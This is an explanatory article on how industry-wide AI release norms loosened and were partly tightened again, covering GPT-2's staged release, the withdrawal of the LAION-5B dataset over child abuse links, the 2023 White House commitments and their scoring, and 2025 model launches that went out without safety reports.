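# Cases where an industry-wide AI release norm was tightened after loosening

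## Release norms, why they loosen, and what counts as a reversal

A release norm is what AI developers generally do, or what others expect them to do, before and when they make a model, dataset or feature available. It covers which dangers they test for, what they publish about the results and what they hold back. Release norms have loosened several times after one developer released with fewer precautions than its rivals. Since 2023, companies, governments and outside critics have repeatedly tried to tighten them again.

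The floor is the lowest standard of care that any company in the industry keeps, and it can be far below the norm. If five developers test their models for three months and a sixth releases its model without testing, the norm is three months and the floor is zero. A ratchet is a process in which one company's looser release makes it harder for rivals to stay stricter, so standards loosen more easily than they tighten. A reversal is a tightening that changes practice, reaches the most permissive companies and survives later competition.

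### The releases of 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with few products, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited the fear that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and called the decision an experiment. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals so that people could study each one before the next came out. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in November.

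Withholding a model was unusual at the time. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, observed that AI researchers usually shared their trained models very openly, and that academics who work on language had reacted mostly with hostility. Even so, the stricter practice spread for a while without enforcement. By August, OpenAI could point to two other developers, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, that had adopted staged release. A third, AI21 Labs, had released only a version of its model equal in size to those already public. But more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by then, and when OpenAI released the full version in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

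Image generators went through the same sequence faster. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) describes opening DALL-E 2 in stages that year, first as a preview for 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then to 1,000 new users a week, and then as a paid beta. Stability AI, a start-up, also began with a hosted version of its model, Stable Diffusion, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the model's weights, or learned parameters, leaked after 12 days. In August 2022 the company released the model with open weights, which means that anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall them. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a safety filter that was on by default but that users could readily adjust. Hany Farid, a specialist in faked images, told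 KQED that getting a copy running took an hour and that it had "zero guardrails". In September OpenAI dropped its waiting list. OpenAI credited better safety systems, while VentureBeat reported the decision alongside the arrival of more accessible rivals, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which drew more than a million users in five days. Meta had released a chatbot three months earlier to little interest, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed the company for being "overly careful about content moderation". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Meta employees were urging faster approvals and that Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm.

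The most detailed account of changes inside a company concerns Google's chatbot, Bard. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that the head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, told staff in December 2022 that products might launch with fairness scores of 80 or 85 percent rather than 99. The threshold for child safety stayed at 100 percent. In March 2023, according to people familiar with the matter, she overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard unready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

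### Why one company's shortcut spreads

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Two companies are each about to release a model and can either test it fully or skip testing. The first number in each cell is what company A earns, and the second is what company B earns.

| | B tests fully | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A skips testing | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

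If company B tests, company A earns 10 by testing and 12 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 5 by testing and 7 by skipping. A therefore earns 2 more by skipping whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip, even if neither is reckless, and each earns 7 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had tested.

A penalty makes testing the better choice once its expected cost, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds 2. For a fine of 15, the break-even chance is a little over 13 percent. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the expected cost is 1.5 and companies still do better by skipping the tests. If it catches one in five, the expected cost rises to 3 and testing becomes the better choice. With a fine of this size, whether companies have reason to test therefore depends on the regulator's ability to find out what they did.

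If B is in another country or outside the law's definitions, the penalty does not reach it, and B skips testing. With an expected penalty of 3, A tests, because testing earns it 5 and skipping earns it 4. The rule does not raise the floor, which B sets, and it leaves A with 5 when A would have earned 7 with no rule. A rule that covered both companies would have raised A from 7 to 10. A company in A's position therefore has reason to support a rule that binds its rivals and to lobby against one that does not.

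Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates it with ice hockey in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which opens with a 1969 magazine report written shortly after the professional player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick. One unnamed player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he did it because the other players did. If the league made helmets compulsory, he said, everyone would wear them "and nobody would mind". Green's teammate Don Awrey vowed to start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that Boston television viewers knew he did not. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots, which is a stronger claim than the one player's remark at the start of Schelling's paper.

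For larger groups, Schelling defines *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain from restraint even if everyone else carries on as before. In the two-company example *k* is 2, since a company that tests alone earns 5, less than the 7 it would get if nobody tested. In some industries, a group much smaller than the whole industry can keep to a standard and still gain from it, though those outside the group gain more. But if enough ships hunt whales without limit, whalers who hold back will not be better off, however many of them there are. Schelling also distinguishes arrangements that last without enforcement once people expect them, such as driving on one side of the road, from those that need continuing enforcement, as release testing does on the numbers above.

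Those numbers could be wrong for AI. They leave out the harm an untested release might do to its maker through lawsuits, lost customers or public anger, and if that harm came to more than 2, the dilemma would vanish without a regulator. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all alter the outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a remark that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash, and another that market forces will probably push firms to release models they privately expect to do great harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues only that competition could create a collective action problem, and leaves open whether it would do so for different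 developers, numbers of developers and kinds of system.

Direct evidence is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half, but brought a growing chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. This is consistent with the ratchet, though it comes from exploratory analysis. The two effects the study set out to test did not appear. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference, and neither did a player's general attitude to risk. The first of these results is in tension with the reasoning behind fines, which is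 that a larger expected loss should deter. Company boards may also behave differently from people playing a simplified game.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion about pledges. The model covers the speed of research but not differences in testing. In it, three competing laboratories go through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. A voluntary pledge on speed therefore achieves little unless it binds every laboratory. The sizes of these effects depend heavily on assumed inputs. The advantage of a common rule over lone restraint is consistent with Schelling's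 example of the whalers.

### Four tests for a reversal

Announcements of new standards are common, and many of them change little. Four tests separate a reversal from an announcement.

1. The written standard rose. Some text, such as a law, a code or a company's safety framework (its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them), asks for more than the previous one did.
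2. Practice changed. Companies did something they had not been doing, and outsiders can see it, for instance in system cards, the reports on capabilities, tests and safeguards that developers publish at release.
3. The most permissive companies were included. A standard that only careful developers adopt raises the average and leaves the floor alone.
4. The change lasted when a rival broke ranks. Where no rival has yet done so, the durability of the change is unknown, however good compliance looks in the meantime.

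A measure can pass all four and still not be the cause of the change. Companies may test more because testing has become cheaper, because large customers ask for it, or because they fear a lawsuit. They may also have written the standard to match what they were already doing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) described a similar problem with treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They argued that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but often because they wrote treaties that required little of them, so high compliance doesn't show that enforcement matters little. The better measure is how far an agreement moves its members from what they would have done without it. This is hard to observe for a release norm, but clues include whether companies outside the measure changed at the same time, whether the change began before the measure did, and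 whether practice reverted once the measure lapsed.

Restoring a lapsed minimum standard also differs from setting a first one. A company that used to publish safety reports on time and has stopped cannot easily claim that doing so is impossible, and its past record provides a baseline. A new duty has no such baseline, so any improvement has to be judged against a guess. GPT-2 was an attempt to set a first standard, since researchers had previously been in the habit of sharing everything. Many later measures combine restored standards with new ones.

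### Whether the earlier caution was worth restoring

Some people in the industry think part of the loosening corrected a mistake. In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as a case of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which it attributed to the belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. It now favours releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. There is some support for this view. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2, and the Inquirer reports that others in the field think public release is the only way to assess real-world harm.

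Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this history. He said the company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which is the method it now recommends, and that the choice was not based on an assumption about a sudden leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He worried more about the burden of proof, because a company will keep shipping if concerns count as alarmist until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

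Brundage has the stronger argument on GPT-2. The argument from learning supports staged release at least as well as fast release, and it supports open weights least of all, because a developer that learns of a harm cannot take the model back. The general point against excess caution still stands, since some precautions turn out to be useless. If a developer first finds that a danger is small and then relaxes a check, the lower standard may be the right one, and there would be no reason to restore the old one. Google's fairness threshold is a different case because, by Bloomberg's account, Gennai's reason for relaxing it was that the company might not have time.

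### The mechanisms

Attempts to restore a minimum standard have relied on six mechanisms, each of which changes a different part of the two-company example. A pledge is a public promise that no law enforces directly, so only the embarrassment of breaking it reduces the payoff of 12 for skipping. The first organised response to the rush after ChatGPT was a set of pledges that companies made at the White House in 2023. Exposure by outsiders, such as researchers or journalists, raises the chance of detection and works best when someone is ready to penalise the company. Liability under existing law lets courts and prosecutors apply old rules to new conduct, but it usually comes after the harm.

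A gatekeeper controls something companies need, such as theatres, ports, insurance or hosting, and can refuse it to those that don't meet the standard. This can wipe out the gain from skipping the standard without a fine. A statute sets both the standard and the penalty, but violations can go undetected or fall outside its reach. The last mechanism is restraint after an incident, when a company that has just seen something go wrong revises its estimate of what it stands to lose by skipping the standard. This can take effect within days, without a legislature or regulator, but it depends on the memory of the incident. Don Awrey vowed to wear a helmet after seeing a teammate's injury up close, but he didn't wear one.

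## LAION-5B, the image dataset withdrawn over child abuse material

LAION-5B was a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, a researcher at Stanford showed that it contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to possess in most countries. Facing both this exposure and liability under existing law, LAION, the non-profit that had compiled the dataset, took it offline at once.

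### How web-scale data displaced curated data

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe the dataset as a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. They took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions came from the text that pages supply for people who cannot see the images. A model called CLIP scored how well each caption matched its image, and the team discarded about 90 percent of the original 50 billion pairs. The dataset did not include the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train on it had to download them from the addresses.

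Earlier datasets were far smaller because people had labelled them by hand. MS-COCO, one of the best known, has 330,000 examples. Researchers then began gathering captions from the web, and in one case relaxed their filters to collect 12 million image-caption pairs instead of 3 million. Companies privately built much larger datasets. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, and another model, BASIC, was trained on 6.6 billion. LAION wanted to give researchers outside those companies something comparable. It strongly recommended that its dataset be used only for academic research, and it tagged most sexual images instead of removing them, so users could decide whether to exclude them.

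The recommendation had little effect on companies. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclose training on LAION data. Google decided against making Imagen public in 2022 after auditing a LAION dataset and finding pornography and racist slurs, according to O'Brien and Hadero's *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (2023). Stability AI released Stable Diffusion the same year.

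*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION's previous, smaller collection, had already described serious problems with its content. When asked about illegal images in a public chat, LAION's lead engineer had said that the team tried to eliminate them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*.

### The Stanford study

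Nobody had measured the problem, partly because searching for CSAM is illegal. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, found a way to measure it without viewing the images. He explained the method in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

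Thiel's team first selected the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexual. It sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces each image to a fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. The team then searched the dataset for entries that resembled the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. To find abuse images not yet in any database, it ran a classifier built by Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. Finally, it compared fingerprints stored with the dataset against a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

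The study found more than 3,200 suspected instances. Outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, or about one for every 5.8 million entries. Thiel considered the count too low because about 30 percent of the addresses he checked no longer worked, and developers might have downloaded those images while they were still up. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

How much these images affected the models is uncertain. According to the study, a model can produce abuse imagery by combining what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children, and CSAM in the training data does not necessarily change its output drastically. The study still describes some influence as likely, and raises the concern that repeated copies would reinforce images of particular victims.

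### Why the withdrawal was immediate

According to the study, having a copy of LAION-5B with the images downloaded "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". LAION distributed only links, so the companies and laboratories that had downloaded the images faced more direct legal risk. Thiel told Hendrix that possession laws usually address something more intentional than a thousand images among almost 6 billion, and that nobody was quite sure how they applied. But after the study was published, anyone who kept an unfiltered copy would have had trouble claiming not to know about the illegal images.

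This made the incentives unusually favourable to removing the images. Keeping a few thousand illegal images among billions gives a company no advantage, unlike skipping safety tests, which saves time and money. Every holder faced the threat of prosecution whatever its rivals did, and complying did little harm to model quality.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the study appeared, and urged users to delete or clean their copies (LAION, 2024). It complained that it had heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist rather than from Stanford, which had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION has a point, because earlier notice would have let it take the links down sooner. But Thiel said he began the work after an outside party reported suspicious content and could not get anyone to act.

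### Cleaning the dataset without publishing a map to it

Publishing a corrected list with the bad links deleted would have let anyone with the old version compare the two and find the addresses of the illegal images. Thiel began the project hoping for a simple clean-up, but by the end he thought the datasets needed substantial reformulation.

LAION removed far more links than it needed to. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse material, and Thiel supplied more. LAION already had fingerprints of the images in its dataset, so it could find matches without opening any links. It had computed them in early 2023 to stop anyone from inserting false samples. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as exposing children's private information.

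On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, in two versions. The "research" version also leaves out entries that scored above 0.95 on LAION's scale for unsafe images and had suspicious words in their captions. The "research-safe" version lowers the threshold to 0.45, which removes most sexual images. Anyone with an old copy can delete every entry that is missing from the new one. Comparing the two no longer reveals which links are illegal, because tens of millions of harmless entries were deleted along with them.

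LAION said 2,236 was an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The figure is an upper bound only for exact copies of images the child-protection bodies already knew. The fingerprints LAION used miss any copy whose file has changed and any image that nobody has catalogued. The wider deletions probably caught some of what the matching missed, because most of the confirmed images had very high scores for unsafe content.

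Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. He had argued since the first week that most of the harm lay in the models.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The model he had most in mind was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the start-up Runway published in 2022 using computing power that Stability AI had paid for. Stability AI first asked the hosting site Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request, according to the Hugging Face discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*. For version 2.0, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, reasoned that an open model could safely learn from images of children or from sexual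 images, but not from both. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that some users objected. They could keep using version 1.5, which the Stanford study named a year later as the most popular model for explicit imagery.

Version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, eight months after the study and one day before the cleaned dataset came out. Users had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The article's writers had been asking the companies why the model was still up, and they thought their questions had prompted the removal. Runway called it a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. The timing favours the writers' explanation, though they are not neutral about the effect of their own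 questions.

The removal had limited effect. Civitai, a site popular with makers of AI pornography, continued to host version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it, and said it would act only on evidence of misuse. No one could control the copies on private computers. A case study published by Partnership on AI (November 2024) found that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse imagery in the dark-web communities devoted to it.

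### The 2024 pledges

By then Civitai had committed to a set of child-safety principles drawn up by two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. It joined in April 2024 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Thorn, 2024). Amazon and Invoke signed later. The companies agreed to avoid training data from sources with a known risk of CSAM, to detect and remove any they found, and to report confirmed cases to the authorities. They also agreed to address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content. Other principles covered testing models for abuse and hosting them responsibly, and every signer agreed to publish its progress.

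The first annual report, by Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, shows how differently the companies interpreted the same promise. Google said that it filtered at several stages and that in 2025 it had found CSAM in datasets before training and reported it. Meta filtered its sources but exempted some, including platforms that it had evidence were already screening. Anthropic, a year after signing, was still setting up fingerprint matching, though it had no models that produced images. Mistral AI reported auditing 100 percent of its datasets, but the figure referred to a general nudity filter, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the year, warns that such filters can miss CSAM. OpenAI said little more than that it took steps to remove CSAM. These are the companies' own accounts, which Thorn did not verify.

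Hosting practices changed less. Thorn (2025) records that by January 2025 Civitai had removed 183 models optimised for producing abuse imagery, but had not started assessing new models before hosting them or reviewing those it already hosted. Pressure from payment companies had more effect on a related problem, leading Civitai to ban models that imitate real people. But the payment companies' influence over Civitai did not stop users from moving more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

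### Whether developers now screen their data

Several researchers who publish datasets have adopted checks that LAION did not make in 2022. Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, ran the least curated of their three sources through PhotoDNA and removed 92 matches, which they judged likely to be false alarms. *mOSCAR* (2024) discarded any document containing an image that Thorn's classifier rated more than 40 percent likely to be CSAM. *MONET* (2026) kept only those LAION images that also appear in the cleaned release, which removed 1.29 million, and then applied further filters. These are only examples, but they suggest that the Stanford study changed what careful researchers expect of themselves.

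A 2025 audit described in the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* found nearly 680 known or suspected images of abuse and other harmful material involving minors in NudeNet, an older dataset of more than 700,000 pictures used to build nudity detectors. NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or relied on a classifier trained on it. LAION's experience had evidently not led the site that distributed NudeNet to check it.

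The clearest sign of change inside companies is a widely misread rise in AI-related reports of suspected CSAM to NCMEC, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, most of them from Amazon. A Bloomberg investigation carried in The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), showed that Amazon's reports came from scanning training data for known images, which it removed before training. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn partly blames a reporting form with a single box for "Generative AI" for leading the press and lawmakers to believe for six months that AI-made abuse images had increased sharply.

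Amazon set its matching so loosely that a high percentage of its reports were false positives, so they don't show how much CSAM it found. They do show that a very large developer was screening at scale. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they screen too. But Amazon gave no information about where its images came from, and NCMEC said it could do nothing with the reports, so this kind of screening protects the model but doesn't help anyone find the victims.

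A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg there had been "a big shift in the last year" in companies asking for help with cleaning datasets. Thorn supplies tools for this work, so it is well placed to know about demand but also has an interest in reporting it. The shift he described came at least a year after LAION's withdrawal, and the study, the pledges and fear of prosecution could all have contributed. New legislation is a less likely cause in the United States. A Senate bill of July 2025, announced by Senator Cornyn (2025), would only encourage developers to screen their training data. The bans that followed the scandal over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok cover the output of AI tools rather than their training data.

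Outsiders cannot check most of these accounts. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it. He suspected that closed datasets had the same problem to varying degrees, and he noticed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion, though safer, came with less information about their training data. A developer that keeps its data private avoids the kind of audit that forced LAION to act.

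## The 2023 White House commitments and the lapse in safety reports

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to the same voluntary commitments on developing and releasing AI. AGORA's archived copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16, FedScoop reported. Elon Musk's xAI was not among them.

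### What the companies promised

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Red-team models before major releases, which means attacking them to find out what harm they can do. Outside experts should take part, and the tests should cover weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies and with governments.
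3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and from the company's own staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other provenance labels for AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish a report on every significant new model, including its limitations and the results of safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
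8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies were already doing some of this. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, thought all seven surely tested their products before release. Outside testing was new, but nobody had settled who would do it, what would count as safe or how long it would take. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, pointed out that several companies also already published some information about their models but withheld the rest for competition and safety reasons. OpenAI had issued a system card for GPT-4 that March. Companies also had their own reasons to guard their weights, which the commitments call core intellectual property.

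Other commitments required more. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, called the promise to share red-teaming methods with competing developers "a pretty significant commitment" in the Macau Daily Times article *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*. *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, complained that the companies could declare success on most points while doing little new. It made an exception for watermarking, because outsiders could see whether the companies had done it.

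The promise to share information soon had an institution to support it. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developing common safety practices, five days after the announcement. The companies must have started planning the forum before they signed the pledge, so the pledge was not the only cause, although the talks that led to it may have helped.

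### No deadlines, measures or penalties

The text sets no dates or minimum amount of testing, and it doesn't provide for anyone to check on the companies or penalise them. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing.

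The commitments' largest gap as a release norm is between testing and release. Ee and O'Brien observed that the text does not explicitly connect red-teaming results to the decision to release a model. A company could test a model, find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without violating the commitments. The text is equally vague about open weights. Meta had chosen to release the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signers were more reluctant, and the agreement allowed each company to continue its approach. Further pledges, made in Seoul in May 2024, were meant to connect test results to companies' responses.

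The scope was also narrow. Where the July text mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 at the time. A developer slightly behind the leaders could therefore release a model without testing it or reporting on it. The wording was intended for the most dangerous models, but it meant the pledge could not raise the industry's minimum standard.

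Under the same wording, many of the companies that joined in September might never have had a model in scope. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced existing model. That covered more developers but still left out any model less powerful than its maker's best.

US consumer law offered one possible way to penalize companies that broke the pledge. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and that it had previously treated broken public promises as violations of this kind. But to show that a company had deceived the public, the commission would have to establish what the company had promised, and phrases such as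 "empowering trust and safety teams" make that difficult.

### The executive order that briefly made some of it binding

The Biden administration did not expect the pledges to be enough, and called them "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

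Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models. The reports would have to cover the companies' training plans, how they protected their models' weights and how the models performed in red-teaming. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

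Unlike the pledge, this made reporting mandatory for companies in scope. But it was weaker in that the reports went to the government rather than the public, and until official testing guidance existed, a company had to report only the results of tests it had chosen to run.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the law firm Wiley explained in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) later that month, told agencies to identify anything they had done under the old order that might hinder American dominance in AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind it as appropriate. The old order's binding requirements had lasted less than 15 months. The new administration did not withdraw the companies' 2023 pledges, which again had no binding requirements behind them.

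### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of those promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards people for reporting flaws, and looked for evidence of each in material that 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgements. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

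The abstract gives an average score of 52 percent, but the detailed results give 53.3. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The averages for each commitment vary even more than the company scores.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
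|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Securing model weights | 23% | 10 |

The abstract gives a lower figure for securing weights, 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero. The difference is due to Palantir, which scores zero in the abstract's figures and full marks in the detailed table. On either count, most signers had published nothing showing how they protected their weights.

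The high score for watermarking is misleading, because companies that make no images or sound got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies did best where publishing information also helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Information sharing was similarly uneven. Every signer got credit for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up after the pledges, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the institute direct access to their models.

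Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for those that signed in September. The gap may reflect differences in the companies' circumstances rather than greater commitment among early signers. Inflection signed in July but scored 37 percent, below the September average. The other six July signers averaged 74 percent, and all of them belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024. They were also large or leading developers, with more staff to write reports and more reason to expect scrutiny. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

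### What the scores leave out

The 23 percent for weight security is a better measure of openness than of security. A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail might help thieves get past them. Some companies also had little to protect, since they mostly used models that others had built.

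A yes-or-no indicator can also err in the opposite direction, by giving a weak effort the same credit as a strong one. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the announcement, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. One insider told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told Transformer that the reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded important problems, such as users tricking a model into helping them do harm.

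The study cannot separate the effect of the pledge from habits the companies already had, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's point about treaties applies here, since companies that help draft their own commitments can be expected to keep many of them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signers report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify what changed.

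Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reports that by November 2024 the companies said they were working to fulfil their commitments, while former employees and board members were taking their warnings to US lawmakers. Both sides could find support in the wording of the commitments, which was loose enough that a company could comply in good faith and still disappoint anyone who had expected the announcement to change much.

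### Three launches without a report in 2025

Public reporting is the easiest of the eight commitments to track, because anyone can check whether a model launched with a report. By 2025 such reports were fairly standard among leading developers. Within four months, three of these developers each launched a prominent model without one.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company said it had tested the model and would publish the card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. Google's explanation makes some sense, since a report written too early may describe a model that later changes. But unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Google gave free users of its chatbot the full experimental model before publishing the card, so the experimental label did little to limit who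 was exposed to it.

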